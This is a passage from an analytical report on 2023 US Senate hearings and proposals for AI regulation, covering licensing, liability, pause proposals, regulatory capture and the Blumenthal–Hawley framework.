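In her prepared text, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery said it would be "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications. She compared AI to a wrench, which people use to assemble desks and to build airplanes, although the rules for desks and airplanes have little to do with the wrench. Under IBM's approach, which it called "precision regulation", Congress would list the high-risk uses of AI and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess the effects and test for bias.

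She also wanted developers to disclose how they had built a model, how it performed and what data they had trained it on. This recommendation does not fit the wrench comparison, because the duty would fall on the maker of the tool, whatever people later did with it.

Graham asked Montgomery whether she agreed that AI needed an agency. She said she had "some nuances" and would build on what already existed, and when he pressed her she answered, "I don't think so." Asked whether AI tools should need a license, she said some potentially should. Graham could not understand how anyone could call the technology transformative and not want an agency for it. Montgomery told Coons that her main reason was that waiting for a new body could delay action on present risks that existing regulators had authority over. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. If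 so, her approach would also need new laws and budgets, although Congress would not have to build a new institution.

Montgomery's answer seemed to change under Booker's questions. He pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, covering emissions, road safety and trucking, and asked whether she could imagine a specialized AI agency in addition to the existing ones. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked whether she would encourage Congress to design one, she replied that Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and understand new risks, and ended, "So, yes." Better-funded existing agencies would also meet that description. Welch, who spoke next, still counted only two of the three witnesses as supporters of an agency.

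The following week Montgomery wrote an opinion piece for The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, in which she argued that Congress should make "every agency an AI agency". She wrote that a new AI regulator would lack the expertise of existing agencies, such as the Federal Railroad Administration's knowledge of railroads, and that creating one would take years and add to existing overlaps in authority. Instead she proposed a "Center of Competence" that would advise the existing agencies on AI without regulating anyone. IBM's position was now the one she had given Graham, whatever she had meant to concede to Booker.

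Hirono made the strongest criticism of the use-based approach. The same AI tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, and she did not see how rules about uses would separate the two. A manufacturer knows whether it is making desks or airplanes, but people can put a general-purpose model to both harmless and harmful uses within one conversation. Montgomery's rules work best when a company adopts a model for a known purpose, such as screening loan applications. They would cover an unfair lender, who would never come before a licensing agency, as the Brookings reply to Altman pointed out. They would do little about a person who privately asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, because no company has chosen or assessed that use. Licenses for the most capable models and rules for high-risk uses therefore deal with largely different harms, and a government could have both.

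### A right to sue

Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He asked why Congress should not simply make AI companies liable in court. He proposed a federal private right of action, a statutory right for harmed individuals to sue, broad enough to allow class actions. People could, for instance, bring evidence that a system had given them false medical or election information.

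Several senators had in mind Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Graham described a mother who had complained three times to a company about bullying on its app. The company did not answer, her child committed suicide, and the family could not sue. When he asked the witnesses whether they wanted to avoid repeating that situation, all three supported some form of liability for harm. Altman later seemed puzzled by Hawley's proposal and asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI. Hawley replied that Section 230 did not protect the company, but that he knew of no federal statute guaranteeing that people harmed by generative AI could sue.

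Marcus expected lawsuits to make many lawyers wealthy but work too slowly, since a case can last ten years or more. He also saw gaps in the law that lawsuits would not fill. For example, it would be unclear which law applied if a foreign government produced billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of being sued works long before a judgment, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion claim. Marcus said he did not want to rule out litigation.

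Both had a point, because how well the threat of a lawsuit works depends on the kind of harm. A person whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime can identify the company and show the damage. But a voter who saw one of a billion false messages may not know that anyone used AI, and has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, although a class action would help with the cost. A company also can't pay more than it has. OpenAI was then valued at more than $20 billion, according to a letter from the trade group Chamber of Progress (2023) and two small-business organizations, and a judgment of $100 billion could have bankrupted it. Once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has nothing more to lose if the disaster is even larger, so lawsuits are least effective at deterring the most harmful disasters.

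Hawley did not say what a plaintiff would have to prove. Montgomery had earlier supported a standard of reasonable care, and Blumenthal suggested to her that a duty of care fits the idea of a private right of action. "Yes, that's exactly right," she said. But in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), dated 5 June, she wanted the rules enforced through regulatory agencies "rather than through a private right of action". She saw no need for a new liability framework, since the courts could work through most questions under existing common law. She also asked for a federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter.

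The two answers are compatible if Montgomery meant only that companies should take reasonable care and that ordinary negligence law already lets people sue when they don't. Hawley's proposal was different, though, and a senator listening to her that day could easily have thought IBM supported it.

Senator Josh Hawley's press release from the same day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), reported the proposal to let people sue but not the discussion of an agency. Hawley only came to support licensing later.

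### The six-month pause

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked about the open letter of March 2023, which he described as a call for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying the letter called for a pause only on systems like a future GPT-5 and supported other research. He said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and instead wanted a moratorium on deployment until developers had good safety cases.

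Marcus held this view before the letter appeared. He and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, published their essay in February. The online magazine Big Think said they suggested halting the public release of unpredictable tools while research continued.

Altman thought the letter framed the question wrongly. If everyone stopped for six months, he asked, what would they do then, "pause for another six?" He wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used before releasing GPT-4 rather than impose a "calendar-clock pause". He expected that developers would one day need to stop because they had found something they did not understand, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model. The letter's six months were meant for writing shared safety protocols, but Altman's objection still applies because a fixed period can end before the protocols are ready.

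He also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. That schedule was close to what the letter called for from OpenAI, but the letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that bound every leading developer.

Montgomery wanted to prioritize ethics and responsible technology rather than pause. When Hawley suggested that a pause might help with that, she said she was not sure how practical it would be. She had already rejected a six-month pause in her prepared text, arguing that "these systems are within our control today".

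Blumenthal's concern about pausing AI development was foreign competition. He said that scientists elsewhere would not stop and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. He supported safeguards but was very worried about "a flat stop sign". Booker said, "There will be no pause," because no body existed that could enforce one. Marcus agreed, and said he had signed the open letter calling for a pause in order to draw attention to the problems and shift effort toward safety research.

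No witness or senator argued for a pause on training. Blumenthal's objection to a pause would also apply to any strict American rule on training, including a license that was slow or hard to get, unless other countries adopted similar rules. Booker's objection was about the institutions that existed in May 2023. An agency with the power to license training, which Altman had proposed earlier in the hearing, could also have enforced a pause on American developers.

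Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, which develops image and language models with public weights, had also signed the March letter calling for a pause. In a letter for the hearing record, Stability AI (2023) mentioned his signature and described the March letter as a call for "greater caution". The company made five suggestions for oversight, none of which was a pause. The closest was that cloud companies might have to report when customers used their services for very large training runs.

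### A million users before a hundred million

Marcus answered Blumenthal by separating research from mass release. He said the United States had to continue its research to keep up with foreign rivals, but a company could release a system to one million or ten million people without offering it to 100 million or a billion. Any risks might then be discovered before most of the harm occurred. This was the closest anyone at the hearing came to proposing a limit on pace, though it would limit only how fast a system spreads. Developers could still train more powerful models as quickly as they liked.

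A small release is more likely to reveal common problems than rare ones. A fault that harms one user in 100,000 would harm about ten people in a release to a million users, and the company could fix it before expanding to 100 million users, where it would harm about a thousand. A fault that harms one user in ten million has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing among the first million users and about a 63 percent chance among the first ten million. Among 100 million users, the company should expect ten cases. These figures assume that the company hears of every case, which is optimistic for something like bad medical advice.

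Deliberate misuse is harder to catch this way, because a person planning an attack may be among the first million users and may hide the plan. Marcus's limit is therefore best suited to accidents, particularly frequent ones, and would need to be combined with tests for dangerous capabilities before the first release.

He did not say how long each stage should last or what a company should have to show before moving to the next. If a system spent three months at a million users and three months at ten million, it would reach a mass audience six months after its first release. The developer could spend those six months training the next system, so the limit would not directly slow the growth of training compute. It might slow it indirectly, because a company with fewer paying users has less money for the next training run.

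Capping users, like withdrawing a license, works only while the developer controls access to the model. Applied strictly, Marcus's rule would require a company that publishes its models' weights, such as Stability AI, to get reviewers' approval for a mass audience before releasing any model that many people might want.

### Capture and concentration

When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it should be regulating. He said Congress might appear to act while nothing really changed, except that small companies unable to bear the burden would be kept out. Hawley complained that the companies would control the agency. Exclusion of small companies and control by large ones can occur separately, since an honest agency can write rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and a captured one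 can be lenient to everyone. The argument that licensing would help the leading AI companies combines both dangers.

A license would probably burden small companies more than large ones if much of its cost is fixed. A hypothetical $5 million application would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but would multiply the cost of a $1 million run by six. In their letter of 16 June to the leaders of Congress, Chamber of Progress and its co-signers wrote that the largest technology companies could easily get past the hurdles a licensing agency would create, but that these would be "ruinous for small businesses and startups". They gave no estimate of the cost. They also objected to a pause, because it would give an advantage to companies that already had AI tools, and complained that Congress had not heard from any small AI businesses at the eight hearings it had held on AI in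 three months.

The agency also has to depend on the companies for what it knows. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" an agency without scientific expertise. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people. He had already promised to send the senators a list of dangerous-capability tests. Kennedy had asked for this help, so none of it was improper, but it shows how readily a government new to the subject turns to the leading company for both standards and staff.

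Another premise is that what the companies want differs from what the public needs. Marcus did not doubt Altman's sincerity, which he told the senators was obvious to someone sitting next to him. He worried about money and ownership. OpenAI had begun by promising to work unconstrained by the need for financial return, and seven years later, he said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft. An agency designed around one executive's good intentions would also have to deal with his successors, who might not share them.

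Finally, Hawley's argument requires capture to be common enough that Congress should expect it. He said this had been the history of American agencies for a hundred years, but he named none. Blumenthal said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he included the Food and Drug Administration, the model for Marcus's review. But an agency can fail without being captured, because it has too little money or a badly written law, so the hearing offered little evidence that capture is common. Even if Hawley was right, his argument would equally support designing an agency to resist capture.

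Durbin could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. People who suspect regulatory capture see such a request as a warning sign, but a company sincerely worried about its own technology would make it too. The details of the request are better evidence of the company's motives. Altman had asked that the pressure fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, which one would not expect from a company trying to burden its smaller rivals.

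Booker found it terrifying how few companies already controlled so much of people's lives, and wondered what would happen if they came to dominate AI too. Marcus feared a combination of technocracy and oligarchy, in which a handful of companies influence what people believe through models trained on data that no outsider has seen. Altman answered that many companies were already building products on OpenAI's models, and that customers were surprised by how little they paid. He conceded that few companies would ever have the resources to train frontier models. Booker was not persuaded that a technology so dependent on a few suppliers could spread power widely. Cheap access doesn't resolve that concern, because the supplier still decides what the model will do and what it costs.

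Altman's concession weakens the capture argument. If the price of computing power already keeps nearly everyone away from the frontier, a license that applies only there excludes few additional competitors. The risk of capture is greater if Congress or the agency sets the threshold low, or lowers it later to keep up with better algorithms.

Stability AI made a related argument in its letter, although it did not accuse anyone of seeking capture. It wrote that public models lower barriers to entry, because developers can build on them instead of starting from scratch, and let outsiders check for faults. It warned that overbroad rules could eliminate this kind of development. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also accepted that extremely powerful models might need extra safeguards. It suggested security guidelines for developers whose models meet set criteria for serious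 risk, which leaves room for something like Altman's threshold. Chamber of Progress (2023) sent the subcommittee a letter on the day of the hearing. It asked for a national privacy law and rules against biased AI, and did not mention licensing. The group complained about barriers to entry only after Altman had proposed an agency.

### Three replies to the capture objection

Congress could exempt small developers, as Altman wanted. In its June letter, Chamber of Progress objected to an agency that would license "AI software" in general, and didn't consider a scheme limited to the most capable models. Marcus's system would have a similar effect to an exemption, because a research project with few users would only have to register. A startup would face the full review when its product was about to become hugely popular, and by then it could probably afford the cost. But an exemption wouldn't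 address Hawley's fear. The leading companies would still deal with the agency constantly, and if it didn't regulate small companies, it would hear from hardly anyone else.

Blumenthal wanted to give the agency real expertise. Officials who can run tests themselves don't have to rely on the developer's account of the results. Marcus wanted independent scientists to have access to models and their training data, and an enforcement body that could carry out its own tests. But many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or may want to later. Congress would have to pay enough to attract some of them, and would probably need rules about moving between the agency and the industry. The advisory center in Montgomery's article has the same weakness, because it would consult leading AI experts and then advise every other agency.

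The courts could also work alongside an agency, although Hawley presented them as an alternative. Graham had told the witnesses that statutes, lawsuits and agencies were all time-tested ways to protect consumers. A victim can still sue a company that has captured its regulator, and Marcus's plan would make suing easier because licenses and watermarks would help the victim find out whose system had caused the harm. If the victim's lawyers could obtain the company's safety case, they could compare what the company had told reviewers with what it knew.

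Lawsuits, too, are harder on small companies, which are less able to pay for a long defense. Congress would also have to decide how a license affects liability. If a company could defeat a claim by showing that the agency had approved its model, a captured agency would protect the company from lawsuits as well.

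## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Hawley added licensing to his own proposals about three weeks after the May hearing, where he had preferred lawsuits to an agency, which he expected the industry to capture. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), a press release of 7 June, lists five principles. The first is still the right to sue, and the fifth is a licensing system. The other three are to stop AI companies from collecting sensitive personal data without consent, keep generative AI away from children, and block trade in AI technology with China in both directions.

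His one sentence on licensing would have required a license for anyone working on generative AI models. He set no minimum size or capability and did not say who would grant the license. Taken literally, the requirement would cover a student training a small image generator, while Altman had proposed an agency that would license only the most capable models. A week later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their first joint AI bill, which dealt with lawsuits rather than licensing.

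### The July hearing

Blumenthal opened the subcommittee's next hearing on AI legislation, on 25 July, by saying he had concluded that the country needed "some kind of regulatory agency". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he then listed rules on which he saw agreement forming between the parties. They included testing and audits, licenses for companies doing high-risk AI development, legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, watermarks, and access to data for researchers. He read out the list before any witness had spoken, although he had seen their prepared statements. Most of it reappeared in the framework six weeks later.

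Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, talked mainly about biological weapons. A six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts had found that existing AI tools could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make such a weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that in two to three years AI systems might supply all of it. He wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, some of them run by outside parties and by national security experts in government. This would in effect be a license, though he didn't call it one, because developers couldn't release a model until it passed. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or an existing one should run the tests, as long as they were in place by 2025 or 2026.

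Amodei also warned that the science of testing was at an early stage. Without good measurements, he said, all the regulatory machinery would be "a rubber stamp". He expected at least one model to pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe, so he wanted a way to recall or modify models. Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, since one company had reportedly used graduate students where Anthropic had used leading experts. Amodei agreed that testers needed great expertise, but thought it was more important for regulators to be able to replace tests they found inadequate.

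Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, explicitly asked for licenses. Licensed people and organizations would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce possible harm and to allow independent audits. He guessed that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, but did not explain the calculation at the hearing. He also suggested that governments stop companies from publishing more large pretrained models. Training one cost about $100 million, which few companies could afford, but anyone who obtained the weights could adapt it to a harmful task very cheaply. This was the closest any witness came to proposing a halt, though it would have let training continue.

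Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, a national agency and outside testing, and also proposed compulsory recalls. If a system broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, its developer would have to withdraw it until it could show that this would never happen again. Russell said he had seen estimates that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. He said no agency could match that, but a company facing ruin after a recall would spend its own money on understanding its systems. Russell also testified that nobody understood how large language models work inside, so a recall rule could slow the industry considerably. But he didn't propose it as a limit on speed, and none of the three witnesses proposed a cap on the growth of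 compute or capability.

Blumenthal still thought a pause would not happen. He compared the industry to the Gold Rush, with everybody "trying to get to the gold" and very few law enforcers. Amodei proposed gaining time by keeping advanced chips and models away from adversaries of the United States. He said this would give the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead. His plan would slow foreign developers and let American ones grow as fast as their safety tests allowed.

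### The five parts

The two senators published the framework on 8 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. The framework was a one-page list of things Congress should do. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

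The framework text from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office begins with licensing. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. They would also have to give the body information about their models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (how they collect and handle data) and reporting harmful incidents.

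The body could audit "companies seeking licenses". On a narrow reading, it could not audit a company that already had its license, or one that had never applied. The senators probably did not intend this, but a bill would have to specify which companies the body could audit. The body would also report on technical progress and on the economic effects of AI, such as job losses. Its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules, to prevent capture and the "revolving door" between the agency and the industry. The senators left the details of these rules open, such as how long a former official would have to wait before joining an AI company.

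Blumenthal and Hawley, both former state attorneys general, also suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside the federal body. This may protect against regulatory capture better than the framework's unspecified staff rules, because an attorney general who answers to a state's voters could act even if the federal agency had become too friendly with the companies.

The second part, on liability, would let the oversight body and private individuals sue AI companies for breaching privacy, violating civil rights or causing other harms. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the liability shield for online services, does not cover AI. It would also prohibit some harms that had already appeared, including nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

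The national security section calls for export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights. For transparency, developers would have to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and let independent researchers obtain the data they need to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Companies would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means, and the new body would keep a public database of models and harmful incidents.

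The last part would protect consumers and children. Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected, who could ask for a human review. Consumers would control how their personal data is used in AI systems, and generative AI involving children would face "strict limits."

### Register or license

Blumenthal and Hawley used the term "licensing regime" in the heading of the first part, but in the sentence that imposes the duty they wrote only that companies "should be required to register". They mentioned "licensing requirements" in the next sentence, but never wrote that the oversight body could refuse, suspend or withdraw a license, or that a company without one must not train or release a model. The text is therefore compatible with two quite different laws, one that only requires companies to register and one that bars them from training or releasing a model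 without a license.

Suppose a developer has all four programs in place, and its tests show that a new model can help a novice make a pathogen. Under a registration law, the developer could release the model after reporting it. The oversight body would know about the danger, and could act once the model had caused harm. Under a licensing law, the body could refuse permission, but only if Congress let it judge the test results. The framework requires a developer to have a testing program to get a license, but doesn't require a model to pass the tests. On this point it was weaker than the proposals from two of the leading companies, because Amodei and Altman had both asked for tests that a model must pass.

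It is also unclear whether the license would be issued to a company or for each model. The phrases "companies seeking licenses" and "developers maintaining" programs suggest a company. In that case, a developer that had qualified once might release every later model just by registering it. If each model needed its own license, the body would have to decide on each one.

Most readers of the framework ignored the word "register". WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the senators wanted to restrict work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. At the subcommittee's hearing on the framework on 12 September, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, compared the license to a driver's license and said that nobody could offer the model or application "until you pass through that gate". Neither senator corrected him, and Blumenthal spoke of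 preventing harm through a licensing regime. The senators clearly meant to propose more than a register, but the framework's text, unlike their speeches, did not include a power to refuse a license.

### Where the provisions came from

Most of the framework's ideas had come up before September, at a hearing, in a witness's written answers or in one of Hawley's announcements, and several changed before the framework came out.

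| Provision | Who had raised it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses from a new body | Altman and Marcus in May; Bengio and Russell in July; Hawley, without a body, in June | Covers models like GPT-4 as well as high-risk uses |
| Audits | Altman in May; Amodei and Bengio in July | The body does the auditing |
| Incident reports | Blumenthal in July, citing aviation | Adds a public database |
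| Conflict-of-interest rules | Hawley and Marcus, who warned of capture in May | Gives the aim, but no specific rule |
| Right to sue | Hawley in May and June | Adds enforcement by the body |
| Export limits | Hawley in June; Amodei in July | Drops Hawley's ban on imports from China |
| Watermarks | Marcus, in the written answers he sent after the May hearing; Amodei in July | Applies only to deepfakes |
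| "Safety brakes" | Microsoft, whose term Blumenthal quoted in July | Means notice and human review |
| Limits for children | Hawley in June | Sets no age |

Safety brakes changed the most between Smith's testimony and the framework. Smith compared them to the circuit breaker in a house and said they would let people shut down an AI system that controlled the electrical grid or the water supply. In the framework, the term covers telling people that AI has made a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. Those rights are useful to someone refused a loan, but they don't provide a way to shut down an AI system that controls the grid.

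It is harder to establish how far Altman's testimony prompted the framework. Blumenthal told the September hearing that he could tie the framework's proposals to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others", though he did not say which. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023) presented the framework as the product of several hearings and named Altman first among the industry leaders involved. These statements are good evidence that the hearings as a whole influenced the senators.

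There is less evidence that Altman himself influenced the framework. He may have persuaded Hawley, who changed his mind soon after the May hearing, but in his press release Hawley gave consumer protection and transparency as the reasons for licensing and did not credit Altman with the idea. Graham, Welch and Marcus had also argued for licenses in May. Brookings noted that Smith made a similar appeal soon after Altman's, and by September Blumenthal was discussing licensing directly with Smith.

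The wording also differs from what Altman asked for. He had told Hirono that licensing was not meant for what existing models could do, yet the senators used GPT-4, OpenAI's own model, as their example. The framework also covers facial recognition, which was not part of his licensing proposal. His testimony probably made it easier for the senators to put licensing first, because few of them could remember a leading company asking for regulation. But the text draws at least as much on Hawley's June principles, all five of which appear in it in some form.

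### What the framework leaves out

The framework contains no numerical threshold, whether for compute, cost, users or test scores. Its only guide to the size of a "sophisticated" model is its mention of GPT-4. OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so an official could not have derived a compute threshold from that example.

The framework also does not explicitly give anyone the power to stop a training run. Companies "developing" models must register, which could mean that the duty begins before training ends, but the only condition with a stated timing is testing before deployment.

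Jon Ossoff, who had asked Altman in May to define what a law should regulate, pressed Smith on this gap, asking whether a company would need the license to train a model, sell access to it or use it. Smith said the answer might vary, but "mostly" it should be a license to deploy. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he thought developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, so that it could monitor the work as regulators monitor the building of a new airliner. This report calls that kind of requirement registration, as distinct from licensing.

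William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, went further. He thought a government could effectively regulate the use and deployment of AI but would struggle to regulate its creation, because people who couldn't build models in the United States would build them elsewhere. He accepted stricter licensing for high-risk uses, such as choosing a medical procedure. He dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as "science fiction, not reality", and wanted a human to stand between a model's output and any action that could do grave harm. The third witness, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought Congress should ask whether some systems should exist at all, but his examples were particular uses of AI, and he did not propose a license for training.

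The framework doesn't limit the size of models either. The oversight body would monitor "technological developments" only to report on them. A company that met all the conditions could make each model ten times larger than the last and release it once licensed. Export controls might slow developers in China and Russia, but they wouldn't affect those in California. No one at the September hearing argued that the purpose of the system might be to slow development. Smith wanted a system in which the government would not "slow everything down", and suggested common industry standards, national rules and international coordination, as in civil aviation.

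The senators also set no deadline for a decision on an application, so a slow agency could delay a release indefinitely, even though nobody had voted to limit the speed of releases. They did not address small developers or models with public weights.

### GPT-4 and facial recognition

The framework's two examples would need different rules. GPT-4 was expensive to create and had many uses, most of which its developer could not foresee. Smith said such models were fairly easy to regulate because there were only "1, or 2, or 10" of them. A developer could test one for dangerous capabilities before release, and a single agency could get to know all the applicants.

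Congress would still have to decide whether GPT-4 stood for a fixed level of capability or a rank among current models. A rule for all models at least as capable as GPT-4 would cover more developers every year as training became cheaper, while a rule for only the most capable models of the day would stay narrow but soon exclude GPT-4 itself. Ossoff asked Smith about this choice. Smith called it "one of the critical questions" and said people in industry, government and universities were still working on it.

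Smith then gave the example of an academic who publishes a small model that does only four things well, but that someone could use to create the next pandemic virus. The framework might not cover this model, because it is not a sophisticated general-purpose one and nobody is using it in a high-risk situation until somebody misuses it. To cover it, the law would need a test for what a model could do, which is the capability threshold that Altman had preferred.

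Facial recognition raises almost the opposite problem. The technology is specialized, many companies can build it, and the danger depends largely on who uses it. The same software can unlock its owner's phone or pick a protester out of a crowd. Because the framework requires licenses for companies developing "models used in high-risk situations", a developer could need a license because of how a customer decides to use its software. A police department that buys the software knows far more than the developer about the intended use, so a rule for the buyer would fit better. The last part of the framework already includes such rules, requiring companies that use AI for important decisions to notify people and offer a human review.

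An examiner can test how often a face-matching system makes mistakes and whether it makes more of them for some groups than for others. But Hartzog argued that a system that works equally well for everyone may simply be a better tool for controlling people. He wanted Congress to ban biometric surveillance in public places, along with emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring. He thought licensing such systems could do harm, because the government would be approving something it should forbid. The senators' framework includes bans for deepfakes and child abuse material, but not for any form of surveillance.

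Hawley told Smith that Microsoft had released a database of ten million faces in 2016 without the people's consent and taken it down three years later, and that China had used it to train its surveillance software. Smith said he was not familiar with that use, and attributed China's lead in facial recognition to the enormous amount of data it collected itself. If Hawley was right, a license for finished models would have come too late, because the data had already spread. The requirement for a data governance program might have helped if it covered the data a company publishes as well as the data it trains on.

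### The critics and the senators' answers

The framework had supporters outside Congress. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) urged lawmakers to enact its licensing proposal for models like GPT-4. Smith, whose company had asked for much the same thing, called the framework "a very strong and positive step".

Technology writers who opposed regulation reacted before they had seen the full text. Techdirt's *Two Of The Absolute Worst Senators On Tech Policy Team Up* argued that licenses, liability and audits for a new technology would kill American innovation and hand the industry to China. It said people are bad at weighing the risks and benefits of a fast-moving technology, so strict early rules tend to prevent imaginary harms and real benefits. The article gave no example or estimate, and most of it was about the senators' records. But its point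 about early rules is a fair criticism of a framework that names an existing product and leaves the definition for later. Blumenthal answered such criticism by saying that he wanted regulation which "permits and encourages innovation". When people told him that existing laws were enough, he replied that airline safety rules do not remove the need for car safety rules.

Researchers were more concerned about definitions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies technology and national security, was open to licensing. Its director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. But CSET argued in its analysis of the framework that Congress had to define the key elements of a licensing system before anyone could license companies properly. The senators answered that they had circulated the document to invite comments and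 had "no pride of authorship". That was reasonable for a first draft, but they still had no answer to Ossoff's questions about who would need the license and for what.

The framework already included the incident reporting and audits that Stanford HAI preferred to a single new regulator, so the remaining disagreement was over whether a new body should also issue licenses. Smith thought one agency could not do everything, and wanted the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, to learn to assess AI while continuing to approve drugs. Blumenthal agreed that existing agencies would keep their roles. Bengio had argued for one lead agency so that the United States could speak with a single voice when negotiating with other countries.

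Senator John Kennedy told the September hearing that his Senate colleagues were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose. He expected them to take small steps. His own small step was a bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that would require consumers to be told when a machine had generated what they were seeing and who owned the machine.

The license conditions were the main difficulty for open-source developers. At the July hearing, Amodei said of a model whose weights have been released, "It's entirely out of your hands." An open-source developer could test a model before release but could hardly run a complete incident-reporting program afterwards. If the oversight body required such a program, the framework might in effect ban publishing the most capable models, although the senators never said they wanted a ban. Stability AI had already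 warned the subcommittee in May that overbroad rules could eliminate open development. The objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* also applies more strongly to the framework than to Altman's plan, because the framework covered facial recognition, which never required a frontier developer's budget.

Blumenthal accepted that open source could be "an extraordinary resource", but said people had already abused it, citing a group that had adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, to make sexual images of people without their consent. He and Hawley had also written to Meta about the leak of its LLaMA model. Amodei, testifying in July, saw little serious danger in small and medium-sized open models, or even in the largest released so far, but worried about those that would follow in two or three years. Russell, another July witness,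 thought the publishers of dangerous models should be liable, as a company would be if it sold enriched uranium in supermarkets. Neither senator said whether the framework would treat small open models differently.

Dally made the most general case against controls. He told the September hearing that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a USB drive, and that no country or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI. His employer sold the chips that any such control would restrict, so he had an interest in that conclusion. Amodei had said in July that chip production had real bottlenecks, and that much of it passed through Taiwan. The two statements can be reconciled, because a government may be able to control the chips needed to train a new model even if it can't control copies of a finished one. Blumenthal compared the problem to nuclear proliferation, where the United States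 restricts certain technologies even though it knows other suppliers exist.

### What became of the other parts

The liability part of the framework was the first to appear in a bill. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) announced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June, almost three months before the framework. The bill would add a clause to Section 230 denying AI companies its protection in civil claims and criminal prosecutions that involve generative AI. Hawley told the July hearing that rights mean nothing to people who "can't get into court to enforce them".

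The bill would have removed a defense, which is a smaller change than creating a right to sue. Someone defamed by a chatbot could already sue for defamation, and the bill would have stopped the company from using Section 230 as a defense. It would not have helped people who had no claim under existing law. The framework went further by asking Congress to fill such gaps. Techdirt objected that the bill would make companies liable even for content that their users had told the AI to produce. In such cases, it is arguable whether the user or the company is the author, which is also why it was unclear whether Section 230 protected the companies at all. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025.

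Hawley returned to liability in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act, introduced the same week as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, his bill with Blumenthal on advanced AI. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the AI LEAD Act counts psychological anguish and emotional distress as harm. It added that the courts had not yet settled how far free speech protects AI companies from such claims, and pointed to two lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after forming close attachments to chatbots. In 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had sat on the subcommittee in 2023, drafted a bill that would repeal Section 230 altogether, according to a critical post by the Free State Foundation (2026).

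On the day of the September hearing, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and two other senators introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Among the witnesses, Dally thought a ban would set a dangerous precedent for speech and preferred disclosure, while Hartzog wanted firm prohibitions, though he too was nervous about banning political speech.

Hawley's concern about personal data led to the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Blumenthal and Welch co-sponsored. According to Reason, the bill would forbid companies to train AI on copyrighted works without the owner's permission, even if they had acquired the works legally. In July 2023 Hawley had asked whether companies should pay people for using their data. Bengio replied that it is often impossible to trace a model's output to a particular piece of data, because the model combines so many sources. Requiring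 permission before training avoids the need to trace outputs.

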